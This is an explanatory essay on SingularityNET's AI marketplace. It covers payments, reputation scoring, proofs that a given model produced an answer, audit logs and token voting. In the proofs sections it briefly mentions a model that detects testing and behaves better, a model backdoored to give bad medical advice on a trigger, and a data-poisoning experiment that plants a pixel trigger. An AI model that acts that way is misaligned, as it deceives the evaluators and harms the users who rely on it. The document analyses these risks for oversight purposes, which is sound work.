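Suppose Tomas has trained a translation model and wants to charge 0.02 tokens for each headline it translates. He writes a file that describes the service and gives its price and his server's internet address. He puts the file on IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds a file by a digital fingerprint of its contents. Then he adds an entry containing the fingerprint to the Registry, a smart contract on Ethereum. The description itself stays off-chain. Buyers can search the Registry by organization, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's guide to its contracts.

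This saves money, because every Ethereum node has to store whatever goes on the blockchain. The fingerprint also protects Maria, because it would no longer match if someone secretly changed the price in the file, which is why SingularityNET tells developers to check it. But the fingerprint covers only the description. Tomas could replace his model with a worse or more dangerous one, and nothing in the Registry would change if the price and address stayed the same.

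Tomas also runs a daemon, a program that sits between the internet and his model. SingularityNET (2024) describes it as an adapter that checks payments and passes requests on, so the model needs no blockchain code. The model doesn't have to belong to Tomas. The daemon forwards requests to whatever web address he enters, and one setting attaches an access key to each request, so he could send every headline to a large company's model and resell the answers. Maria would have bought a translation on a decentralized network, but she couldn't tell from the ledger whose AI produced it.

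### Ten tokens and 250 calls

Maria runs a news site and has 250 headlines to translate. Paying for each translation separately on the blockchain would be slow and would add a network fee every time.

SingularityNET uses payment channels to avoid this. Two parties set money aside on the blockchain, keep a running total between themselves, and settle later. *Payment Channel (aka., State Channel)*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the example of an electricity company that tracks a customer's use during the month and settles the bill on-chain at the end.

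Maria moves 10 tokens into the Multi-Party Escrow, a smart contract that holds buyers' deposits, and uses them to open a channel to Tomas. Until the channel expires, she can't withdraw the tokens by herself, and Tomas can take only as much as she has signed for. The contract stores the channel's number, both parties' addresses, the amount and the expiry date, measured in Ethereum blocks.

For the first headline, Maria's software queries Tomas's daemon for the total she has promised him so far. The software signs this query together with the current block number, and the daemon rejects a number more than 10 blocks out of date, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to reuse an old query. The daemon returns zero, and the software adds the price, signs a promise to pay 0.02 tokens in total, and sends it with the headline.

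*Signatures used for Authorization in Daemon* (2024), part of the daemon's documentation, lists the contents of a payment: the address of the escrow contract, the channel's number, a counter, the amount and the signature. The payment has no field for the headline or the translation. The daemon checks that the signature is genuine, that the total has risen by the correct price, and that the channel has enough money and is not about to expire. Then it passes the headline to the model and returns the translation to Maria.

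Maria promises 0.04 tokens in total with the second headline, 0.06 with the third, and 5 with the 250th. Each promise replaces the last, so Tomas needs to keep only the newest one, but he must not lose it because he can't forge another. He also can't pretend that Maria has already promised more than she has, because her software checks its own earlier signature. SingularityNET's tutorial demonstrates this with a program that adds 10 and 32 and then multiplies 6 by 7. According to the tutorial, a buyer can keep making such calls without any on-chain transactions until the channel is empty.

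Finally, Tomas's daemon sends the promise of 5 tokens to the escrow contract. The contract checks Maria's signature, pays Tomas and raises the counter by one so he can't use the same promise again. Maria can spend the 5 tokens left in the channel on 250 more headlines or withdraw them once the channel expires. If Tomas had forgotten to claim his tokens before then, she could have withdrawn all 10.

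The design protects Tomas and Maria well against theft. Tomas has a signed promise before he does any work, and Maria can stop after losing 0.02 tokens if the first translation is gibberish. It doesn't protect her against errors she fails to notice. The daemon counts a call as successful when the service returns a response, so it adds the price to Maria's total even if the response is a fluent mistranslation.

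### What the blockchain contains afterwards

Anyone can look up Maria's deposit, the opening of the channel and Tomas's claim, but these entries don't show whether she made 250 calls at 0.02 tokens each or one call at 5 tokens.

| Information | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Names of the organization and service, fingerprint of the description | Registry, on-chain |
| Deposit, parties' addresses, expiry date, final payment | Escrow contract, on-chain |
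| Price and server address | Description file on IPFS, off-chain |
| Latest promise to pay | Tomas's storage until he claims |
| 250 headlines and translations | Maria's and Tomas's computers, if they keep them |
| Model weights and training data | Tomas's computer, or that of whoever supplies his model |
| Harm to other people | No record |

The identities in the table are weak too. An Ethereum address proves that the same key signed two messages, but one person can create hundreds of addresses.

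If Maria were a criminal and had Tomas's model translate 250 fraudulent emails, the on-chain entries would be the same. Investigators might identify her from her address through an exchange where she bought the tokens. To find out what she did with the AI, they would need the emails, which only she and Tomas might have. A company that serves its own model can search all its customers' requests for signs of fraud, while on the marketplace each provider decides whether to keep records and whether to look at them. This gives Maria more privacy but makes misuse harder to detect than on a well-run corporate service.

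Providers can turn on a daemon feature that sends statistics about requests and responses to a separate metering server, which is an ordinary server outside the blockchain. Proving which model ran, or that it ran correctly, would require methods that a payment channel does not include.

The payment records limit corporate control over money. SingularityNET cannot quietly change Maria's balance or keep Tomas's earnings, as a company running an ordinary app store could. That matters to Tomas, but it gives Maria no say over how his model works.

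### Who can list a service and who can remove it

Anyone who pays Ethereum's fees can add an organization and its services to the Registry. The contract stores names and fingerprints and cannot run a model, so no safety check takes place at this stage. The organization that adds an entry can later change or delete it.

Most buyers would start at SingularityNET's marketplace website, which its developer portal describes as showing "a curated set of services" from the Registry. This gives SingularityNET considerable influence over which services find customers. During curation, a daemon setting can restrict calls to authorized users, so reviewers can presumably try a service before the public does. But the daemon's documentation doesn't describe any test of whether a service is dangerous. Tomas could also pass even a strict test with one model and then switch to another.

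If SingularityNET dropped Tomas from the website, he would lose customers, but his service could keep running. Maria's software needs only the address of the escrow contract and the description of the service, and Tomas could email her the description. To shut him down, someone would have to persuade him, his hosting company or a court. This helps protect a translation service for dissidents from a government that wants to silence it, but it equally helps someone selling a program that writes convincing scams.

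Other parts of the system also depend on SingularityNET. According to an undated description by Built on Cardano, the marketplace was using a centralized copy of the Registry because searching Ethereum was slow and expensive. By default, the daemon fetches service descriptions from an IPFS server at SingularityNET's web address. It also uses SingularityNET's signing keys by default to approve free trial calls, according to a 2026 copy of the daemon's instructions held by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A provider can remove the keys, but visitors to the marketplace website then lose their free trials.

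These arrangements are sensible for a small marketplace, and a central reviewer can at least hide an obvious scam. But they also give SingularityNET much of the control over which services people find and try, even though the Registry is open to everyone.

### The reputation system

SingularityNET's researchers also worked on a reputation system, which could steer buyers away from bad services without anyone having to remove them. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, adapted an algorithm called weighted liquid rank for this purpose. A rating counts for more if the purchase was expensive and if the buyer has a good reputation. A seller's score for a given period is:

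score = sum of (buyer's reputation × rating × payment)

Suppose Maria has a reputation of 0.5 and gives Tomas the top rating of 1 for a 10-token purchase. This adds 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 to his score. If a friend of Tomas with the same reputation gives him the same rating for a 0.1-token purchase, it adds 0.05. A cheat would need 100 such purchases to match one honest rating from Maria. The program then scales all the scores to between 0 and 1 and blends them with the sellers' previous reputations.

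An optional setting replaces each payment with its logarithm, so that rich buyers don't dominate. It also makes cheating easier, because the friend would need only about 25 purchases to match Maria's, instead of 100.

The team tested the algorithm in a second paper, *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019), by simulating 1,000 buyers and sellers trading every day for six months, with nine buyers for each seller. In the initial simulations, a fifth of the participants were cheats, who made ten times as many purchases as honest participants to praise one another. Buyers never sold anything, so nobody could rate them. The researchers therefore dropped the part of the algorithm that weighs each buyer's reputation and relied on payment size.

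The reputation system worked well when honest purchases were 100 times as large as the cheats' purchases. With the best settings, it recognized 97% of honest participants and mistook no cheats for honest ones. Honest buyers' losses to scams fell from 0.06% of their spending to 0.04%. When honest purchases were only 10 times as large, losses did not fall under any of the nine combinations of settings in the main experiment. In the worst case they rose to 1.32%, about 22 times the loss with no reputation system. A badly tuned system can be worse than none, probably because buyers trust scores that the cheats have inflated.

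The simulation also assumes that cheats spend little on each fake purchase. In practice, someone who owns both the buyer's and the seller's wallets gets the money back and pays only the fees, so large fake purchases may be affordable. The scores also measure customer satisfaction, so a criminal who receives 250 excellent translations of fraudulent emails has good reason to give Tomas the top rating.

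The researchers kept developing the algorithm. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022) reports several generations of it, tested on real and simulated data from social networks and marketplaces, and *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026) continues the work. A separate design document, *Reputation & Voting Weight System*, proposes using reputation to weight votes in Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant program. It is unclear whether the live marketplace has ever used the algorithm to rank its AI services.

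### Services that describe and hire one another

Maria chose Tomas's service herself, but the founders planned for AI programs to hire one another. To do that, a program has to find a suitable service, understand what it does, decide whether to trust it, and pay for it.

Payment is the most developed part. SingularityNET's software for buyers, *snet-sdk-js*, can select a channel with enough money in it and call a provider's daemon. The escrow contract also lets Maria name a separate key for signing promises, so she could give a program access to one channel but not to the rest of her tokens. But a human developer still chooses the service in advance and writes the program's code for calling it.

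AI-DSL was planned as a language in which services would describe themselves to one another. According to its project page, each service would state what it does and what resources it uses, and software tools would check whether several services could work together. Eventually, a user could describe a task precisely and the tools would find and combine the right services.

For example, one service might double whole numbers and another might halve even numbers. The first always produces an even number, which is what the second needs, so a checker could prove that they work together before anyone runs them. If a third service added 1 in between, the checker would reject the combination.

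The AI-DSL team explored this approach in Idris, a programming language that can express such guarantees and check proofs of them. By May 2021 they had formalized simple arithmetic services and some trivial facts about costs and performance. By October 2022 they had written three standard machine-learning algorithms in Idris and proved a "descending property" for each, which roughly means that training does not increase the error. The project page calls the work "mostly exploratory" and lists no releases.

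This could help with safety if people could state safety requirements as exactly as "the result is even", but nobody knows how to write "never help a poisoner" in a form that a checker can verify for a large AI model. A proof about one program also doesn't protect Maria if Tomas runs a different one.

Meanwhile, companies have developed simpler ways for AI programs to describe themselves. Anthropic introduced MCP, a protocol that lets a server list the tools and data it offers, and Google introduced A2A, which lets agents advertise their skills and give one another tasks. *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard, would add three registries for agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. Programs could then hire one another on Ethereum without AI-DSL or SingularityNET's marketplace, using protocols from two of the companies whose dominance SingularityNET wanted to prevent.

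### Fetch.ai's agents and Ocean's data

Fetch.ai's personal agents act for buyers. Miller (2025), in *Fetch.ai Unveils the First AI-to-AI Payment System for Autonomous Transactions*, reported that these agents could make bookings and pay for them without a person stepping in. They can pay by Visa, in FET, or in USDC, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Because Visa is an option, agents can hire one another without a blockchain payment. With any of the three, a misguided agent could spend its owner's money before the owner noticed.

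On Ocean Protocol's data marketplace, a datatoken gives its holder access to a particular dataset. Some owners don't want buyers to copy their data, so Ocean also developed compute-to-data, in which the buyer's program runs where the data is stored and the buyer receives only the results. A hospital could let researchers train a model on its X-rays without handing over the images. The hospital would still have to check the program, because a malicious one could hide parts of the images in its results.

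Compute-to-data reduces a privacy risk that SingularityNET's payment channels don't address. But the ticket on the ledger records only who gained access, not what the resulting model can do or how people use it. Under its terms, Ocean Protocol's marketplace can tag a suspect publisher or dataset as in "purgatory", following policies that anyone can read.

### How much people use the marketplace

SingularityNET's public technical documentation gives no current figures for active services, paid calls, customers or revenue. The organization probably has some of these figures, because its product listing on SoftwareOne, a software reseller, includes tracking successful calls among the platform's functions.

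An outsider who added up the claims from the escrow contract would get a poor measure of demand. The total would leave out free calls and any sales in ordinary money, which the listing also offers as a way to pay, and it would include fake sales by providers who opened channels to themselves. It also wouldn't give the number of calls, because one claim can cover a single call or thousands. The missing figures matter for safety because Goertzel expects a large network to stay ahead of its copies, and outsiders can't tell without them whether this network is growing.

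Ecosyste.ms includes an automated security assessment from August 2025 that scored the daemon, the program that handles the marketplace's payments, 5.3 out of 10. Developers were maintaining the program and had made 30 changes in 90 days. But the assessment found approved reviews for only 5 of 12 sets of changes, and the downloadable versions had no digital signatures to let providers confirm their source. An automated score is a rough guide, and low marks for procedure don't prove that the daemon is insecure. Still, Goertzel's argument relies on thousands of participants finding and fixing weaknesses in the open, and the daemon was not getting that much attention.

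### The AI on offer in late 2026

The marketplace now takes payment in FET. Alchemy's *SingularityNET*, a page in a directory of blockchain projects, describes three other products as under construction: ASI:Chain; ASI:Cloud, which rents out graphics chips; and ASI:Create, which is meant to help people launch agents.

Developers can already experiment with part of this on a development network for ASI:Chain, for which the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance gives out free test tokens. The network is good for finding bugs, but it can't show how well the finished chain would resist attackers, because they have little reason to break in while the tokens are worthless. IT Brief UK reported that developers also had access to Hyperon Alpha, an early version of the AGI framework. Goertzel said the team now had very fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, and there was "still work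 to be done".

By late 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hyperon has no comparable achievements. That doesn't prove Goertzel's design will fail, and he expects it to improve quickly once it runs at scale. But if a company builds AGI first, on its own computers, the marketplace's rules and records will not apply to it.

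The network could offer more capable AI right away by reselling access to corporate models. This would make the marketplace more useful, but its members would not control the AI. The company that owned a model could still retrain it, raise its price or cut off access. If it cut off access, every service that depended on the model would stop working but would still be listed in the Registry.

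## What a ledger can record and prove about an AI system

SingularityNET's ledger records payments and cryptographic fingerprints of service descriptions, which reveal almost nothing about what an AI did. Developers could provide better evidence by using a blockchain to record which model they were running, what data they trained it on and what went wrong. Cryptographers have found ways to link such records to a model's answers.

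### Audit trails

The fingerprint Tomas publishes for his service description is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even a small change to the file produces a completely different string. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

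Suppose Tomas's model gets a dosage wrong in a hospital leaflet, and 12 patients take too much of a drug. Tomas writes an incident report, keeps the file, and puts its hash on Ethereum. A year later, while looking for investors, he changes "12 patients" to "2 patients". An investor who hashes the new file gets a string that doesn't match the one on the ledger, and Tomas can't alter the old entry.

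But if Tomas had written "2 patients" on the first day, the false report would still match its hash. If he had written no report, the investor would have nothing to compare. He could also delete the file, and nobody could reconstruct it from the hash. Or he could publish hashes of two different reports and later show only the one he prefers. The hash proves that a particular file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since.

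A developer can cover a huge dataset with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. They hash every document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash is left. To prove later that one of a million documents was in the set, the developer has to show only that document and 20 hashes. This doesn't prove that the developer trained a model on the dataset. It doesn't prove that the dataset was any good either, because a poisoned document also has a valid hash. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, points out that an unalterable record helps auditors but can't by itself stop someone from poisoning the training data.

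Developers can hash a model's weights in the same way. An auditor who tested a model in March can then check whether the file the developer hands over in June is the same one. Maria can't do this because she receives only a translation, not the weights.

### A public record of AI accidents

Clifton and colleagues suggest using blockchains to keep a permanent public record of accidents and mistakes by AI systems. They compare this to aviation, where sharing such information has done a lot to improve safety.

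Aviation's records are useful mainly because of the institutions behind them. A plane crash is hard to hide, and government investigators can demand evidence and work out the cause. American pilots can report smaller mistakes to a confidential NASA program, which removes their names before it publishes anything. Reporting an unintentional violation often lets them avoid a penalty.

Many AI accidents are much easier to hide. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may never find out that an AI wrote it, and a developer who discovers the problem has good reasons to keep quiet. A permanent public ledger could discourage reports, because an employee who accidentally included an identifying detail could never remove it. A report that explained how to get weapon instructions out of a model would remain available to everyone. If anyone could post, companies could also post false accident reports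 about their competitors.

Somebody would therefore have to check the reports and keep dangerous or private details off the ledger, which would hold only summaries and hashes. The remaining benefit is that neither a developer nor a regulator friendly to the developer could quietly erase a recorded accident. That would be useful, but it wouldn't ensure that accidents are reported.

### Proofs that a particular model gave an answer

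An audit trail is more useful if Maria can check that her translation came from the model on record. A cryptographic proof lets her do this without seeing the model's weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. When Maria sends a headline, the provider runs the model, expresses the run as a very large set of equations, and computes a proof that the committed weights and Maria's headline satisfy them. Maria's computer checks the proof without rerunning the model. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

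Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it because a random test exposes almost any error. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing A × B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column of 1,000 random numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests based on the same idea.

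Maria has to trust the mathematics, the checking program, and whoever told her which commitment belongs to which model, but not the provider or the maker of its chips.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, would take about 23 days. By November 2026, proving had become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the firm MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic had just released. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents an independent researcher's attempt to prove answers from models as companies actually run them.

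| System | Model | Hardware | Measured cost | Hides the weights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 text tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One H100 | 1 second for about 111 text tokens, in batches | Yes | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | Intended to | Song |

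A Sable proof for 4,096 text tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices and takes about 50 times as long as running the model. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives nearly the same range. People would pay for a proof of a medical or military decision, but probably not for a proof of a headline.

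Sable's proofs cover an entire reply, including the random selection of words, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the one that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve can check a whole stored reply with a looser test, but a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable's proofs leak information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

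Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic involves rounding that varies from machine to machine. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Unless a provider serves the whole-number version, the proof will therefore be about a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

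Song avoids this by letting the provider run the original model and then proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction s of the work is bad and the checker samples k pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Ten samples catch the problem 99.9% of the time when half the work is bad, but less than 10% of the time when 1% is bad. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a provider who secretly uses a cheaper model, but poor at exposing one who alters a few words in an important answer. At Song's default settings, a provider could get away with skipping just under half the work every time.

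Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also propose sampling, because full proofs for models with billions of parameters took hundreds of seconds per query. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of randomly chosen layers on models up to Llama-2-70B, with only one run at that size.

Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to answer one challenge of 512 text tokens, for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Developers train large models on trillions of text tokens, so proving an entire training run this way would take far more computing time.

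### Re-execution, deposits and challenges

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to let other people rerun the model. The provider locks up a deposit in a smart contract and publishes an answer. For a fixed period, anyone can repeat the computation and challenge the result. If the two runs disagree, both sides compare their results at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on. In a run of a billion steps, 30 comparisons narrow the dispute to a single step, which the contract can execute itself. Whoever got that step wrong loses their deposit.

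*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have made this work for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs without graphics chips. On one RTX PRO 6000, a modern graphics chip, Solberg's program takes 1.86 seconds to rerun the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same 4,096 text tokens that take 92.5 seconds to prove. At the same rental price, the rerun costs about an eighth of a cent.

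The saving requires more trust. At least one honest person has to check each suspicious answer before the deadline, and that person needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the random numbers it used. Outsiders can't rerun a secret model, and Maria may not want strangers to read her headlines before she publishes them.

Rerunning every answer would double the cost of the service, so checkers would normally rerun only some of them and rely on deposits to discourage cheating. Suppose a provider saves an amount c by faking an answer, and the checkers catch a fake with probability p. The provider gains c with probability 1 − p and loses the deposit, D, with probability p. Cheating loses money on average if

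p × D > (1 − p) × c, or D > c(1 − p)/p.

If the checkers catch 5% of fakes, p is 0.05 and the deposit has to be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times c. If a fake translation saves Tomas 1 cent, he has to risk more than 19 cents. (If he keeps the cent even when he is caught, the figure rises to 20.)

The deposit also has to grow with the number of answers awaiting a check. If Tomas fakes 1,000 translations at once, he can expect 950 to go undetected and save him $9.50, so losing a single 19-cent deposit wouldn't deter him.

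The formula is less helpful against people who want more than to save on computing. If a doctored answer would let someone steal $1 million, the deposit would have to be over $19 million. Someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake may not care about losing the deposit.

Deposits also require an objective test of correctness so that a smart contract can determine which providers to penalize. A machine can definitively check whether a particular model produced a given text from a given prompt, but not whether a translation is good. Token holders could vote on quality instead, but then providers would lose money for disagreeing with the majority, and a group with enough votes could take deposits from honest competitors.

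Running a model again is an unreliable way to check a provider's output. Computers round fractions as they go, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, and a tiny difference can change one word of the output and then everything after it. An honest provider could therefore lose a deposit because its chip produced a different output from the checker's.

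*Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* made training runs of two small models, ResNet-50 and GPT-2, match exactly across three types of Nvidia chip by using extra precision and sharing decisions about rounding. The published version of *TOPLOC* instead compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values and allows for small differences. The fingerprints use 258 bytes for every 32 text tokens, and in the tests they detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Checking was also much faster than the original run.

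### Trusted hardware

The third approach uses a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the provider loads a program and a model, the chip hashes them and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Maria's software then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. If the signature matches, she knows which program and model are running, as long as the seal holds.

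This is the fastest of these methods and, according to Xia and colleagues, the one industry uses most. They cite a design that cut the running time of VGG-16, an image classifier, from 26 times that of an unprotected run to 1.09 times. VGG-16 is tiny by current standards, and the figure is for Intel's SGX technology, so it may not apply to large language models on graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip also has a sealed mode.

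Maria now has to trust the manufacturer, its keys and the physical security of the chip. Attackers have extracted secrets from SGX through side channels such as timing or memory use. Song adds that the approach ties a service to particular chips. The risk of attack may be greater on an open network than in a company's data center. Lui and colleagues note that cloud companies can inspect their machines' drivers and firmware, while a stranger on a decentralized network might install older versions of them to bypass the protection.

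The larger drawback for SingularityNET is that a few chipmakers would control the evidence. Even if thousands of people owned the machines, a flaw in one manufacturer's product could make all their signatures worthless.

### A proven answer can still be a harmful one

All of these methods can show that a named model produced an answer, but not that the model is honest, harmless or well-meaning. If a developer trains a model to give bad medical advice whenever a patient mentions a certain drug, every proof will still be valid because the model follows its weights exactly. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information that a model gets from outside tools, so an answer with a valid proof can also repeat a false claim from a website.

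Developers could, however, prove the results of behavioral tests. The developer first commits to a model, so it can't adjust the weights after seeing the test. An examiner then writes 1,000 dangerous requests and publishes a hash of the list. The developer runs the model on each request and proves that the model produced each answer, and a program counts the refusals. Anyone could verify that this model refused, say, 998 of the 1,000 requests.

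At Sable's speed and price, proving 1,000 tests of 4,096 text tokens each would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64. A company that keeps its weights secret would need a system that hides them, such as FlashProve. If another AI graded the answers, the developer would have to prove the grader's work too.

Later proofs could then show that customers were getting the model that passed. A requirement to prove every answer would stop Tomas from swapping models after SingularityNET's review. This is a real safety benefit and probably the best use of these proofs.

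But a proof doesn't improve the test. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of similar requests. At a million such requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase that no examiner would think to try.

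Every change to the weights creates a new model with a new hash, and someone has to test it again. This would be a serious problem for a self-rewriting system like Hyperon. If an AGI changed itself every hour, its latest test results would always be for an earlier version. The proof systems whose computing requirements have been measured also prove computations by ordinary neural networks, which are only one part of Hyperon.

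### What blockchain AI projects have tested

Projects that sell tokens for AI networks have published little evidence of their own. Witt, Fortes and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*, examined projects whose tokens were worth more than $10 million in total, along with a few smaller ones with unusual aims. They looked closely at 20 that use a blockchain as their core infrastructure, including SingularityNET. Only a few had peer-reviewed papers on their theory, and none had published tests of their performance. SingularityNET's researchers had simulated a reputation algorithm by then, but with invented buyers and sellers, so this doesn't contradict the finding.

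Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 71 studies and found no widely adopted decentralized AI network, so they had no successful networks to compare.

Lui and colleagues tested defenses that such networks might use. They poisoned a set of clothing photographs so that a small pattern of pixels would make an image classifier label a picture "sneaker". With 0.5% of the photographs poisoned, the attack worked 98.4% of the time. The best defense, which limits how much the model can learn from any one photograph, cut this to 51.3%. It also made training take more than three times as long and reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 91.7% to 84.5%. With 5% poisoned, the attack worked 98% of the time despite the defense.

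In a second, more encouraging experiment, the team tested four ways to catch someone who submits a stolen add-on for the language model Qwen2.5-7B as their own work, and all four worked. The zero-knowledge proof took only 0.18 seconds, but it verified a property of a 10-megabyte add-on, a much smaller task than proving a reply from the whole model.

In the third, an attacker tried to copy an image classifier by sending it 500 queries. The copy's accuracy was 15.3% without a defense and 13.3% with the best one. Random guessing among the ten types of clothing would give 10%, so the attack barely worked even without a defense, and the result shows little about how well the defense works. All of these experiments ran on one MacBook Pro, so they don't show how well the defenses would work among thousands of strangers with money at stake.

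Measurements of the 2026 proof systems on large models show that checking such a model's answers is now practical for important decisions, which it wasn't when the two 2024 surveys first appeared. But Sable and FlashProve don't depend on a token network. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify whether developers are complying with requirements to slow down. If that works, outsiders could check some of what a corporate lab does without the lab giving up control of its model.

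### Signed logs without a token

A regulator could keep an audit trail without a blockchain. Whenever Tomas released a new model or had an accident, he would send a hash to the regulator and to four independent auditors. Each would add it to their own log with a date, a signature and the hash of the previous entry. If the regulator later dropped an entry, the auditors' logs would show that it was missing. Someone would have to corrupt the regulator and all four auditors to change the history unnoticed.

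The web already uses this approach for website certificates. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in public logs, which several organizations run and anyone can inspect. The logs use Merkle trees, and nobody needs a token to read them or add to them.

Song objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating. The same is true of a provider's blockchain entry. In both cases, copies held by other people stop the provider from changing the statement later, but only a proof, a rerun or an inspection can show whether it was true.

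The proofs don't need a blockchain either, and most are too big for one. Witt and colleagues report that the average Ethereum block is kilobytes in size. A Sable proof for 4,096 text tokens is about 141 megabytes, and a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes. Developers would have to store the proofs elsewhere and put only their hashes on the ledger. A regulator could download a Sable proof and check it on one processor core in 19 seconds.

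Re-execution can also work without a token between rivals that don't trust each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that hashes and reruns computations. The system can use existing AI hardware and keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility. Guards and inspectors make sure the machines are wired correctly, which no ledger can do. *AViD Workshop 2026* covered the same problem in sessions on recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing.

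A deposit must be something of value, but it could be dollars in an escrow account, which would be more reliable than a project's own token. If Tomas had put up 20 cents' worth of a token and its price fell by half, his deposit would be worth 10 cents, and cheating would be profitable again. A regulator can also fine a company far more than any deposit, provided the company is within its jurisdiction.

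A public blockchain is more useful when people can't agree on a regulator or a set of auditors, for example because they live in rival countries or fear that their own government would falsify the log. Even then, they could use Bitcoin or Ethereum rather than create a new token. With a Merkle tree, they could combine a day's reports from every developer into one hash and publish it for the price of a single transaction.

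## Voting by token and the power to stop a harmful system

An audit or a proof can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone then has to decide to stop it and have the power to do so. SingularityNET's founders wanted the network's members to make such decisions together. The SingularityNET Foundation still makes most of them, and neither the Foundation nor the members can switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer.

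### Who decides what

In the white paper, the founders described a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative". According to Built on Cardano, token holders would vote on changes to the network, but only votes from holders with a high enough reputation would count, and the Foundation would also have to approve each change. Every month, holders would get "benefit votes" to choose useful tasks, such as research into a disease, that the network would pay AI programs to do. The second white paper added a timetable. A 51% majority could pass minor changes in the first two years and major changes in the next two. From the fifth year, major changes would need 65%.

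By 2024 the Foundation had given up much less power than this. The fullest account is SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a review led by the network's elected Supervisory Council. The council had publicly opposed the Foundation that spring over the merger with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, so its members had reason to be critical. But one of the four main authors worked for the Foundation, so the review is less likely to be wrong about how the Foundation operates.

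| Decision | Who made it in 2024 | What token holders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and AGI research | The Foundation's leaders, especially Goertzel | Nothing binding |
| Division of newly created tokens | The Foundation, which also signed for the wallets | Vote yes or no, with 65% needed to pass |
| New members of the alliance | A council with two people from each organization | Vote yes or no |
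| Deep Funding grants | The Foundation set the budget and held the money | Choose among projects |
| Whether an AI service is safe enough to offer | No independent body | Nothing |

Only the Foundation could call a vote. It also chose the question, which wallets qualified, and the date it counted their tokens. The vote on dividing new tokens was only advisory.

The Deep Funding grant program gave the community more say. It was due to receive 30% of the new tokens, compared with 50% for the Foundation, and voters rated the projects using a form of square-root voting. But only about 100 wallets took part, and the council thought most of them probably belonged to teams competing for the grants. Fewer than 100 voters had elected the council, and its members wrote that they "had no idea why the voters had voted for us".

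The council's most serious criticism was about safety. Developers could list a service on the marketplace, or win a grant, without satisfying any ethics committee or passing a safety test. The Foundation was working on a framework for managing risk, but it had no practical influence yet. The council wrote that SingularityNET was spending increasing amounts on development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". As a simple measure of progress, the council suggested at least one case in which someone inside the network stopped a Foundation project for reasons of ethics or safety.

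A year later, Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, still described a mixture of votes by token holders and oversight by the Foundation.

### How 6% of the tokens can win a vote

Suppose a network has 1 billion tokens and each one carries a vote. If the holders of 10% of the tokens take part, they cast 100 million votes. Someone who casts 60 million of those votes, with 6% of the supply, has a majority and decides the result alone.

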